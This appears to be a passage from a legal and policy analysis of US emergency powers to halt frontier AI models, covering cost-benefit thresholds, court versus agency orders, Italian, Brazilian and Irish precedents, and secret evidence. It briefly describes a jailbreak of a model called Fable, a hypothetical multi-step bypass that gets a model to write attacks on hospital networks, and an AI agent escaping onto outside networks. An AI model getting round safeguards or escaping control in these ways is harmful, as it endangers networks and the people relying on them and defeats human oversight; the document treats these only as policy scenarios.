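A halted company's lost revenue also differs from the loss to the public. When a customer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI for three weeks, OpenAI gains much of the revenue that Anthropic loses. The public loses the value of work that people do late, badly or not at all because of the halt.

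Nobody has good figures for the cost of the outage. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, called the harm to its business existential, though a company seeking a court order has good reason to describe its harm that way. In *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a general briefing from the law firm Spencer Fane, two lawyers complain that customers had neither notice nor a say, and advise companies to arrange tested backups. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, also suggests using several models, but concedes that this is "potentially costly and inefficient". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls on every internal tool that sends data to a restricted model. These precautions could eventually cost more than the outage, because companies that never used Fable may pay for them too.

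During the outage, defenders of computer systems missed flaws they would otherwise have found. If they would have closed 500 serious flaws in that time, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $20 million breach before someone else closed it, the expected loss would be only $10 million. But a single flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use could cost far more, so the average may be a poor guide.

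Suppose the outage cost $30 million a day, or $540 million in total, and officials feared a $10 billion attack. If the order averted half the loss, the attack had to be at least about 11% likely to justify the order on cost. If rival models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic argued, and the order averted only 5% of the loss, even a certain attack would not have justified it on cost. The dispute over rival models therefore mattered more than the exact daily cost.

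A similar order would cost more now. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $183 million a day, so halting all its models for 45 days would interrupt about $8.2 billion in sales. The assumed $50 million a day is about a quarter of its daily revenue, a plausible share for an established flagship model.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The formula treats a permanent loss the same as a recoverable loss of equal size. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this can be a mistake in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a natural area that planners could develop now or later, but could not restore once developed. When better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even to a planner who is not averse to risk.

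Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose publication would bring $3 billion in benefits, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause $10 billion in harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $3 billion minus $2 billion, or $1 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Now suppose a month's delay would cost $200 million, and a test during that month would show whether the model is dangerous. The developer would publish only in the 80% of cases where the model is safe. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × $3 billion − $0.2 billion = $2.2 billion, more than twice the value of publishing at once. But if nobody runs the test, the delay just wastes $200 million.

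The argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can still withdraw the model after a bad result, and only the harm done in the meantime is permanent. Halts can also do permanent harm, since a small company that goes bankrupt in the third week of a halt will not recover when the model comes back.

### Users who depend on the model, and rivals who continue

The harm from a halt also varies from day to day. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records for its night staff has the most trouble in the first hours, before it can arrange a substitute. The developer may lose more in later weeks, as customers sign contracts elsewhere. A 72-hour halt could therefore do considerably more than a fifteenth of the harm of a 45-day one. If the danger comes from anonymous users, officials could exempt hospitals and similar users or give them a few hours' notice.

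Halting one company's deployment could raise the risk if it sends millions of users to a less careful rival, and halting its training can let such a rival take the lead. When several models share a dangerous ability, applying the same narrow restriction to all of them would usually do more good than shutting down one.

### False alarms

In the earlier example, a test that was right 90% of the time flagged 116 models, 98 of which were safe. An agency that halted every flagged model would be wrong more than five times in six.

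Mistakes like these weaken later orders. Judges may become less willing to trust the agency, and customers may move to models that no US order can reach. According to Spencer Fane, five Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" encouraged customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models. If many customers did so, future halts would avert less harm. Anthropic's results so far show little sign of such a shift. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes that to complaints about its models and competition from OpenAI's Astra.

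A halt can be a good decision even if the danger never materialises. If officials correctly put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, then in nine cases out of ten no catastrophe would have happened even without a halt. The public may still count those nine as false alarms. Officials can limit the damage to their credibility by publishing their estimate with the order, along with as much of the evidence as they safely can.

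### Developers who report less

The prospect of a halt gives developers a reason not to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require them to report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model, and would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules. A developer that hid one incident for 45 days would risk $45 million in fines. If it reported the incident and the Secretary halted its model for 45 days, it could lose $2.25 billion, or 50 times as much.

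Comparing the fine with the losses from a halt exaggerates a developer's temptation to hide an incident. Most reports would not lead to a full halt, employees may reveal what happened, and a company caught hiding an incident could face both the fine and the halt. But the fine is too small to rely on alone. Congress could raise it, and could also promise that a developer who reports promptly will face only the narrowest order that would contain the danger.

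Outside researchers face a similar problem. Amazon was selling Fable through its own cloud service, and its report of the jailbreak led to the loss of that product. The next company to find a flaw might tell the developer and try to avoid involving the government.

### Acting on low probabilities

The main argument for acting on a low probability is the size of the possible loss. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). For a $1 trillion loss, the table's threshold for a one-week full halt is 0.044%, or about 1 in 2,300. Engineers already act on odds like that when they design some large dams to survive a flood expected once in 10,000 years. Waiting for a high probability could also mean waiting until the attack has begun.

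But officials can use this reasoning to justify any halt if they can assume any loss they like. For a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold falls to about 1 in 230,000, which nobody can reliably distinguish from zero. General forecasts don't help either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that estimate covers all AI, so an official can learn almost nothing from it about one model over the next 45 days.

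The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against every action that might cause serious harm would also forbid precautions, because they create risks of their own. Suppose a halt removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack causing $1 trillion in damage. If it also stops defenders from finding a flaw in power-grid software, and so adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an equally bad attack, the overall risk is unchanged. An official who counts remote dangers from the model must also count those the halt would create.

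Sunstein still supported precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that officials consider the costs of the precautions and the new risks they create. This approach is reasonable for halts too. A low probability of a very large loss should be enough to justify one when officials have evidence of a specific way the loss could happen and can prevent it at low cost. Officials could still be required to show probable cause for the underlying facts.

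### Shorter and narrower orders

A short order makes mistaken halts less expensive if officials use the time to check their evidence. Halting the 98 safe models for 45 days would cost $2.25 billion per model. If officials instead halted them for a week and ran a second, independent test that is also right 90% of the time, nine in ten would return after seven days and the rest would stay offline for another 38. The average cost per model would be $350 million plus a tenth of $1.9 billion, or $540 million, about three-quarters less.

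The second test would also wrongly clear one in ten dangerous models, so officials should keep monitoring a model after they release it. A week may be too short for the test, since OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm Astra's hacking ability.

Narrower orders can save even more, but only if the developer can throttle a system without shutting it down. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have that ability, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

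Officials should compare a full halt with the best partial restriction as well as with doing nothing. Under the table's assumptions, a one-week partial restriction against a $10 billion loss is worthwhile once p passes 0.58%. Moving from the partial restriction to a full halt costs another $315 million and averts only another 20% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 16%. Between those figures, the partial restriction is the better order. If no partial restriction would work, for example because an agent has already escaped onto outside networks, the threshold for a full halt is 4.4%.

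## Choosing between a court injunction and an agency order

Officials who decide that a halt is justified can ask a judge to order the developer to stop, or an agency can issue the order itself. To get an injunction, the government must first persuade the judge. An agency order can take effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer must then argue for lifting it.

### Temporary restraining orders and injunctions

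Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge issue a temporary restraining order, which bars a party from doing something until the court can hold a hearing. The judge can issue the order ex parte (after hearing only one side) only if the government gives specific facts under oath that clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the developer could respond. The government's lawyer must also describe in writing any attempt to notify the developer and explain why the judge should not require notice.

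An ex parte order must give reasons and lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for good cause by up to the same length of time, and any longer extension needs the developer's consent. After giving the government two days' notice, the developer can ask the judge to dissolve the order. The federal government does not have to post the bond that Rule 65 requires of other plaintiffs, so a developer halted by mistake would have no bond to claim against.

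For a longer halt the government needs a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), whoever asks for one must show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
- the balance of hardships favours it
- the injunction is in the public interest

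Judges generally apply the same four factors to restraining orders. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it can injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required a likelihood, and added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the whales in any case.

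Like the pesticide law's "likely" test, that requirement is hard to meet for a rare catastrophe. Congress can write a different test, but in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Court held that judges should apply the traditional factors to a federal agency's request unless Congress clearly directs otherwise. A statute that has judges decide whether to halt AI training or deployment should therefore specify how probable the harm must be.

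Rule 65 provides only a procedure. The government also needs a law that lets it sue, and it may not have one for an AI model. When it has such a law, a court can halt software quickly. In 2011, the Justice Department sued the unknown operators of Coreflood, a network of computers infected with password-stealing software, under statutes that authorise suits to stop fraud and illegal interception. A federal judge in Connecticut, after hearing only from the government, allowed it to run substitute servers that sent infected machines a command to stop running the program. Those statutes would not cover a laboratory that openly trains a dangerous model, because it is not committing fraud or intercepting communications.

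Government lawyers might fall back on *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the United States sue to end a railway strike that was blocking the mail and interstate commerce, even though no statute specifically authorized the suit. A modern judge would probably hesitate to extend that case to an industry that Congress has debated regulating but has so far left alone.

### What Congress chose for products and workplaces

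Congress has used both agency orders and court injunctions, sometimes for nearly the same danger. A federal mine inspector can clear a dangerous mine immediately, but an inspector who finds an equally serious danger in a factory can only warn the workers and the employer, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (1970) lets a judge restrain the dangerous practice. A restraining order issued without notice lasts at most five days, compared with 14 under the ordinary rule. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to sue, a worker at risk can ask a court to order the Secretary to do so.

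As the Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), Congress considered letting Labor Department officials close workplaces on their own authority, but rejected the idea after employers objected to giving the officials so much power.

Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act also uses the courts for emergencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue over an "imminently hazardous" product, and the court can order its seizure or recall, or a public warning. The commission can sue while its own slower proceedings continue. In December 1986 it voted to bring such a case over all-terrain vehicles, which it had linked to hundreds of deaths. The Justice Department filed the suit on December 30, 1987, together with a preliminary settlement. The case took a year to reach a judge because the commission depended on another department to file it. If legislators choose the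 court route for AI, they should let the expert agency file for itself.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Three foreign regulators have halted AI services or training at short notice. All three were enforcing privacy law, so the dangers were far smaller than those a US halt power would address. But the cases show how each procedure works in practice.

The president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted alone in issuing *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), which restricted OpenAI's use of the personal data of people in Italy, effective on receipt. Anyone who defied the order risked up to two years in prison. Its evidence was press coverage and a check of ChatGPT. The president found that OpenAI did not tell people it collected their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on it, and did not verify users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information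 about people. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) and the Garante's later decision, a bug that exposed the titles of some users' conversations had prompted the inquiry, but the order doesn't mention the bug.

OpenAI blocked Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, and offered to cooperate. The two sides met by video on April 5. On April 11 the Garante listed nine measures in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the halt once OpenAI had completed seven of them, including a privacy notice, a way to object to training and an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the order.

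The investigation continued and ended in a €15 million fine in November 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's base in Europe in February 2024, before the Garante imposed the fine, and under EU privacy law the pending case should then have moved to Ireland. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and it was not asked to review the 2023 halt, so three years after the halt no judge had examined the evidence for it.

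### Brazil and Meta

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train AI on users' public posts. On July 2, six days after the change took effect, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop. The ANPD's board relied on a technical report by the agency's inspectors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the inspectors found that Brazilians had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form, and that Meta had notified Europeans of the change by email and in its apps but had not notified Brazilians.

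The order set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for disobedience, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. That was about $9,000, a trivial amount for Meta. Meta asked the board to reconsider, but the board refused on July 10 because the company had promised improvements without dates or proof. The board did give Meta more time to certify that it had stopped, accepting that confirming this within five working days was not technically feasible. A regulator may therefore not know for weeks whether a company has obeyed an order that took effect immediately.

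The ANPD lifted the halt on August 30, after Meta agreed to simplify the opt-out and to notify users 30 days before it began using their data. It kept the ban on training with data from under-18s. It did not decide whether Meta could lawfully train on users' data without consent, which was the main legal question, or what should happen to any data Meta had already used.

### Ireland and X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had to seek a court order after X, the social network, refused its requests to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its AI system Grok. X had started using the posts on May 7, 2024. The commission applied to the High Court on August 6, and the judge, Leonie Reynolds, allowed it to give X short notice of the hearing, according to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024).

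The commission could have asked for an order without telling X. Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018* (Law Reform Commission, 2018) allows an ex parte order on a sworn statement, for no more than seven working days. The order is binding even if an official notifies the company only in speech, as long as the official produces a copy of the order.

The best evidence against X came from its own letters, in which it admitted that it had introduced a dedicated opt-out only in July and that a technical mistake had kept the opt-out from some users. At the hearing on August 8, X's lawyer asked for more time. RTÉ's *Social media platform X to pause using European user data* reports that the judge would not adjourn without an undertaking, a formal promise to the court. X called the requested orders "draconian" and said it had used less than 0.001% of Europeans' public posts, but it promised to stop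 using the data at 10:30 the next morning.

On September 4, X made its undertaking permanent and the judge struck out the case, as the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced. The undertaking required X to delete the data but not to withdraw any model. The commission had also asked X to defer the next version of Grok, but it came out the week after the first hearing. The court never ruled on whether the training was lawful, and the commission opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025.

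| | Italy, ChatGPT | Brazil, Meta | Ireland, X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Agency's president | Agency's board | High Court judge |
| Company heard first | No | No | Yes |
| Start of halt | On receipt | Immediately, with later proof | Three days after the application |
| Main evidence | Press reports and a check of the service | Inspectors' report | The company's own letters |
| Length | Four weeks | 59 days | Permanent for the disputed data |
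| How it ended | Agreed measures | Approved compliance plan | Permanent undertaking |

Having to go to court may slow an agency mainly by making it reluctant to start. The Irish court needed only three days, but X had been training on the data for three months before the halt, and the commission spent much of that time corresponding with the company. The Brazilian authority could act within a week because it needed nobody's permission.

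The judge also obtained a halt without deciding the technical dispute. X needed time to prepare its defence, and she made the pause a condition of granting it. A US judge could set the same condition for a developer that wants two weeks to answer an evaluation of its model. This would work better for a training run than for a public model that earns money every day.

An agency order can also end up in court. ByrneWallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* (2026) describes how the Irish commission used its own powers to order TikTok to suspend some transfers of data abroad. TikTok appealed, and the High Court stayed the suspension order pending the appeal.

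### The EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without a judge's approval. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

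The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. This power is close to an emergency halt order for deployed models, but it would do little about training because the Act excludes research and development on a model before its release.

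National authorities deal mainly with AI systems, the products built on models. An authority that finds a system risky and in breach of the Act can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country. Privacy regulators keep their separate powers, and the Garante used its urgent procedure again in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

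### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state attorney general sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report a serious incident or to follow its own published safety framework. It does not expressly empower the attorney general to seek an order stopping a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have granted that power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The attorney general could still seek an injunction under the state's unfair competition law by arguing that a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. A judge who agreed might order the company to follow its framework, but that would stop a release only if the framework required the company to hold the model back.

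New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties similar to California's and cut the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anyone planning to seek an injunction under the act should check the amended enforcement section. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct in a business. Like California's unfair competition law, it requires an underlying violation, so it may not reach a developer that meets every disclosure duty while running a dangerous model.

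### Speed, expertise, independence and secrecy

An agency can act faster than a court, which matters most when the danger will last only hours. A judge can sign a restraining order the same day, but lawyers must first draft the complaint and find a witness who can swear to the facts. This delay matters much less when the harm is a week or more away.

Agencies usually know more about the technology than courts do, and they can gather evidence before an emergency. When complaints about Grok reached the ANPD in January 2026, its inspectors had already tested the system repeatedly. Few judges could assess a hacking evaluation unaided, and at an ex parte hearing the only experts would be the government's. But an agency's knowledge helps only if the official who signs the order uses it.

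The best argument for using a court is that judges are independent. Commerce restored Anthropic's models after the company made promises about future ones. A judge has no policy on future models to advance, and would have to tie the order to the danger the government had proved. But judges tend to defer to officials on national security, as the Supreme Court did to the Navy in *Winter*. The government can also often choose where to sue, and may pick a sympathetic court.

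The difference in secrecy between an agency order and a lawsuit is smaller than it seems. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was private until the press obtained it. Lawsuits are normally public, and a public filing that describes an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers, but judges can seal such details and read sensitive statements in private.

An agency usually has to sue to enforce its own order, so the government will need a judge anyway if a developer defies it. A developer that disobeys an injunction is already in contempt of court.

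### An agency order that a judge must confirm

Congress could let an agency halt a model at once and make the order lapse unless a judge confirms it within days. Other US laws already work this way. Police can arrest a suspect without a warrant, but under *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991) a judge must generally decide within 48 hours whether there was probable cause. In an emergency the Attorney General can authorise foreign intelligence surveillance without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days.

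Italy has a weaker safeguard. The Garante president's order against OpenAI would have lapsed unless the authority's board ratified it within 30 days, which the board did on April 8. This requirement protects against one official acting rashly, but the board belongs to the same agency and had no duty to hear OpenAI before ratifying the order.

Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's 72-hour limit, the June order, which arrived on a Friday evening, would have expired on Monday evening unless the government had gone to court. The government would have had to put its evidence in writing over the weekend, and Anthropic could have shown a judge its tests of rival models within days. The judge might still have upheld the order, perhaps for Fable alone. A 72-hour limit that includes weekends requires a judge on call.

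The limit also works if an AI agent escapes. The agency would stop the training run within the hour and have network logs to show the judge by the third day. By then the developer might have closed the security gap, and the judge could let training resume offline.

It works less well for a disputed capability. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm Astra's hacking ability, so on the third day the government would have had only preliminary results. At this stage the judge should ask only whether there is probable cause, as for the first order, and whether a narrower restriction would be enough. A confirmed order could then run for the 14 days that Rule 65 allows and be extended once for another 14. Together with the first three days, that gives evaluators 31 days before the government must prove its case in full.

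Judges may approve whatever an agency sends them, particularly if they hear only the government, so the developer should take part in the confirmation hearing. Officials may also disregard the cost of a 72-hour halt, which is $150 million at the $50 million a day assumed earlier, and an agency could repeat the halt. The statute should bar a second order on the same facts if a judge has refused to confirm the first or the agency has let it lapse.

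This compromise is better than either route alone when harm could occur within days. If officials can wait a week, they should apply to a judge for a restraining order and notify the developer.

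## Using classified or confidential evidence

A developer challenging a halt order before a judge or an agency can't answer the evidence without knowing what it is, but officials may have good reasons to keep some of it secret. An informant or an intercepted message may have revealed that foreign hackers are using the model, and disclosure could expose the source. The evidence may include a working method for bypassing the model's safeguards, which other people could copy. An employee who reported the danger could lose their job if the company learned their name. A report from a rival company may contain that company's trade secrets, such as its testing methods.

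These secrets don't all have the same legal protection. Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a bypass that a private company discovers is not automatically classified. Under the main US cases, the government may withhold classified evidence from the company it acts against, but must usually disclose the rest.

### The forced sale of Ralls's wind farms

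The leading case involving a company is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls was an American company whose two Chinese owners held senior posts at Sany, a Chinese manufacturer. In March 2012, Ralls bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. One site was inside restricted airspace where the Navy trained, and the other three were within seven miles of that airspace.

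The committee, a group of federal agencies known as CFIUS, reviews foreign purchases for security risks. Ralls sent it a 25-page notice, answered its questions and gave a presentation. On July 25 the committee ordered Ralls to stop construction and stay off the sites. On September 28 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the four companies within 90 days. The committee did not describe the threat in its orders, and the President said in his only that there was credible evidence of one. Ralls could not infer the concern from the location, because other foreign-owned turbines already stood near the same airspace.

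The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, so Ralls challenged the procedure. The court held that Ralls had a right to know about the action, see the unclassified evidence and rebut it before losing its property. Ralls's meetings with officials were not enough, because it could not address concerns that nobody had explained. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it had to negotiate over a letter that gave no reasons.

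The court also revived Ralls's challenge to the committee's amended stop-work order, which had lasted only 57 days before the President replaced it. Orders that short expire before the courts can finish reviewing them, and Ralls planned to buy more wind farms, so the same dispute could arise again. An AI developer could use this argument to continue a lawsuit after a brief halt ends.

Ralls won but did not get its wind farms back. In November 2014 a district judge told the committee to hand over the unclassified material, list anything it withheld as privileged, and reconsider after reading Ralls's reply. According to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, the President's order stayed in force, and the judge refused to let Ralls sell assets worth $6 million for $50,000.

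Mayer Brown's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* (2014) reported that the committee then produced 3,487 pages and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents. Nova Daly, who once headed the committee's work at the Treasury, told Inside Defense that not much in such files can be shared. The page count suggests that officials can release more than Daly said, but it doesn't show how many pages explained the threat.

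Ralls and the government settled in November 2015 without releasing the terms. Martin (2015), in *CFIUS*, reported that the committee let Ralls sell the development rights to an investor, and that Ralls said it could use Sany turbines in its other US projects. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that the government wanted to avoid a ruling on whether the committee could issue such orders without the President. The dispute had lasted more than three years. A halted AI model would be obsolete by then, so its developer needs the evidence behind the order within days.

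### Why secrecy does not excuse a lack of notice

*Ralls* followed the D.C. Circuit's *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The Secretary of State had designated two Iranian opposition groups as a single foreign terrorist organisation. The designation blocked their money in US banks and barred anyone in the country from supporting them. The groups had no chance to see or answer any of the evidence beforehand.

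The State Department argued that national security justified hearing the groups only after designating them. The court said that the need for secrecy affects what the government must disclose, but doesn't by itself explain why it can't give notice first. The Secretary could show classified evidence to the judge alone. But unless the Secretary showed a "particularized need" to delay, the groups were entitled to a warning, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the designation. The Secretary's duty to consult other cabinet members was no substitute for hearing from the groups.

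The court left the designations in place while the Secretary reconsidered them. The Secretary renewed the People's Mojahedin's designation in September 2001 and decided in May 2003 to keep the National Council's as well (D.C. Circuit, 2004). A developer that wins on the same ground might likewise get a new hearing while its model stays offline.

The D.C. Circuit applied the rule again in August 2026, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. The Defense Department had listed Hesai, which makes sensors for self-driving cars, as a Chinese military company without first showing it the unclassified evidence. The department argued that a company with advance notice could hide its ties to foreign governments. The court found this argument too general, especially since Hesai was already on the list. It also refused to treat the error as harmless just because Hesai had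 not said what evidence it would have submitted.

Classified evidence alone does not justify halting a model without notice. An official who wants to do so should therefore record what this developer could do with a day's warning, such as copying the weights abroad, or what harm could occur during that day.

The D.C. Circuit has not settled whether an order can rest mainly on secret evidence. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), it noted that its terrorism cases had never decided whether a decision "relying critically on undisclosed classified material" satisfies due process. One of the three judges, Karen Henderson, thought the court's precedents already allowed this. One report in the file described possible plans for an attack in Baghdad but included a statement that its ultimate sources were unknown. The court told the Secretary of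 State to identify which sources she found credible and what each was meant to prove. A halt order based on intelligence should meet the same requirement.

### The FRONTIER Act's promise of "all information"

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce, at the hearing on a provisional order, to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied in issuing the order" and to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The House bill makes no exception for classified evidence, and section 8 has no procedure for handling it at the hearing.

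Other parts of section 8 allow secrecy. The Secretary's reports to Congress may include a classified annex, and the Secretary may redact a final order before publishing it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer would argue that the drafters knew how to protect secrets and chose not to do so at the hearing. On that reading, the Secretary must either disclose a piece of evidence or issue the order without relying on it.

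The government would reply that Congress doesn't normally force the executive branch to reveal intelligence without saying so clearly. It could cite the 2001 decision, which described control of classified information as a "privilege and prerogative of the executive".

The D.C. Circuit has rejected a similar demand that rested only on the Constitution. Two Panamanian men whom the Treasury had designated as drug traffickers argued that the government had to produce its underlying evidence or drop the designations. According to Justia's *Fares v. Smith* (2018), they lost without having disputed the government's claim that further disclosure would be calamitous. A halted developer could rely on the words "all information" and could also dispute how much harm disclosure would do.

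The bill sends every challenge to the federal trial court in Washington, so these precedents would bind the judge. The judge would probably try to avoid a direct conflict between the statute and the executive's control of secrets. The judge could require full disclosure of the unclassified evidence, give people with security clearances access to the rest, and uphold the order only if the disclosed evidence was enough. The Supreme Court, for example, decided the 2025 TikTok case without using the classified evidence the government had filed. If only secret evidence supported the halt, the judge would have to confront the question left open in 2010.

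The record-access rule covers only information the Secretary "relied" on, which might not include a test that cleared the model but that the Secretary rejected. Congress should extend the rule to everything the Secretary considered, and specify how the hearing officer must handle classified material, informants' names and other companies' trade secrets.

### Summaries, cleared counsel, private inspection and special advocates

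An unclassified summary tells the developer what the government says the model did or could do, without revealing the source. In a 2012 case involving the charity Al Haramain, the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that officials must sometimes provide one. An earlier Ohio decision found that a late or inadequate summary can violate due process, according to Midpage's *Waked Fares v. Smith* (2017). A summary's weakness is that the government writes it, and a vague claim such as "The model can assist with cyberattacks" gives engineers nothing to check. A useful summary would identify the version tested, the date, the type of target, and how much help the model gave.

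Cleared counsel are lawyers with security clearances who can read the secret evidence and challenge it on the developer's behalf. This gives the developer a much better chance to expose a mistake, but the lawyers can't discuss what they read with colleagues who lack clearance. A lawyer may also miss a technical flaw that an engineer would notice. The executive branch decides who gets a clearance, and the process can take months. The government should therefore clear a few engineers and lawyers at each frontier developer before any emergency. Evidence containing only trade secrets requires no clearance, but a judge can order the developer's outside lawyers and experts not to share it with the company.

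When a judge inspects the evidence privately, the developer knows that someone outside the agency has confirmed it exists. But the judge hears no opposing argument and may not be able to assess a hacking test. In the 2001 case, the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Secretary had enough information "on the face of things", and that standard is unlikely to reveal that a test was wrong.

A judge might rule without reading the secret evidence. When the Defense Department listed the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company, it redacted its entire explanation for one required finding. The trial judge upheld the listing without examining the unredacted report. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit concluded in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the judge was wrong to treat the unclassified record as sufficient for that finding. DJI's lawyer, Derek Shaffer,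 said in Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026) that it was "tough to be guessing at the government's rationale".

Private inspection works better when the main case is public and the secret material only adds detail. According to Law.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026), a court in a sanctions case decided the same month found private inspection sufficient because the unclassified record documented the central allegation of involvement in oil sales that benefited an Iranian military force.

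Britain uses special advocates in some national security cases. These are security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party in a closed hearing. They can cross-examine officials and press for more disclosure. But after reading the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the excluded party without permission. If the government claimed that a model had attacked a particular server, the advocate might be unable to ask the developer whether the server was part of an authorised test.

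In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their security-cleared advocates effective instructions. A US system of such advocates for AI halt orders should adopt that rule and give each advocate a technical expert who also has clearance. The system would be most useful when the government cannot safely give anyone at the developer a security clearance.

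### A bypass that only the developer can fix

Suppose a government tester finds that a series of harmless-looking requests gets a public model to write working attacks on hospital networks. The Secretary takes the model offline and tells the developer only that "a bypass technique" defeats its safeguards. The developer's engineers could try thousands of known techniques without finding this one. Even if they fixed several flaws, they wouldn't know whether the one the tester found was among them.

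If the Secretary instead gives the exact requests to a few named engineers, they can repeat the attack within hours. They can also search the model's usage logs for earlier attempts, suspend the accounts involved and warn any hospital at risk. Then they can train a classifier to block the technique, as Anthropic did in June with help from Amazon's report. The developer could also use the requests to contest the order, for example by showing that the attack code doesn't run.

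If the government tells the developer about the technique, more people will know it, and one of them might leak it. But outsiders cannot use the technique on the hosted model while it is offline, so the halt is a relatively safe time to tell the developer. If the technique also works on other companies' models that are still running, the government should warn those companies privately at the same time.

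Disclosure also makes the repair harder to test, because a developer that knows every prompt can block those prompts and little else. If the government has 200 variants of the attack, it could disclose 150 and keep 50 for the final test. If the repaired model blocked 149 of the disclosed variants (99%) but only 30 of the withheld ones (60%), the repair would be too narrow, and the Secretary would have good reason to keep the restriction.

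Even if a court reads an exception for classified evidence into the record-access rule, other provisions of the FRONTIER Act support telling the developer what the danger is. An order must describe the dangerous circumstances "with reasonable particularity", and a developer halted without notice must promptly get an opportunity to fix the problem. That opportunity is of little use if the developer doesn't know what the problem is. The redaction rule would still let the Secretary keep the technique out of the published order.

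An intelligence agency may object to sharing an attack technique with an AI company if it learned of the technique by watching foreign hackers. The company's engineers need the prompts to repair the flaw, but they don't need to know who used them or how the agency found out. Government testers could reproduce the attack and hand over only their own results. If the repair itself would alert the hackers that they were being watched, a judge could privately weigh that risk against the risk of leaving the flaw in place. The agency should not make that decision alone, because it may want to keep using the technique itself.

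## Free speech objections to halting a model

A developer can argue that a halt order violates the First Amendment even if the government discloses its evidence and holds a prompt hearing. The developer might claim that the order stops speech before it happens. It might also claim that officials issued the order to punish the company for something it had said, which needs different evidence.

### Prior restraint

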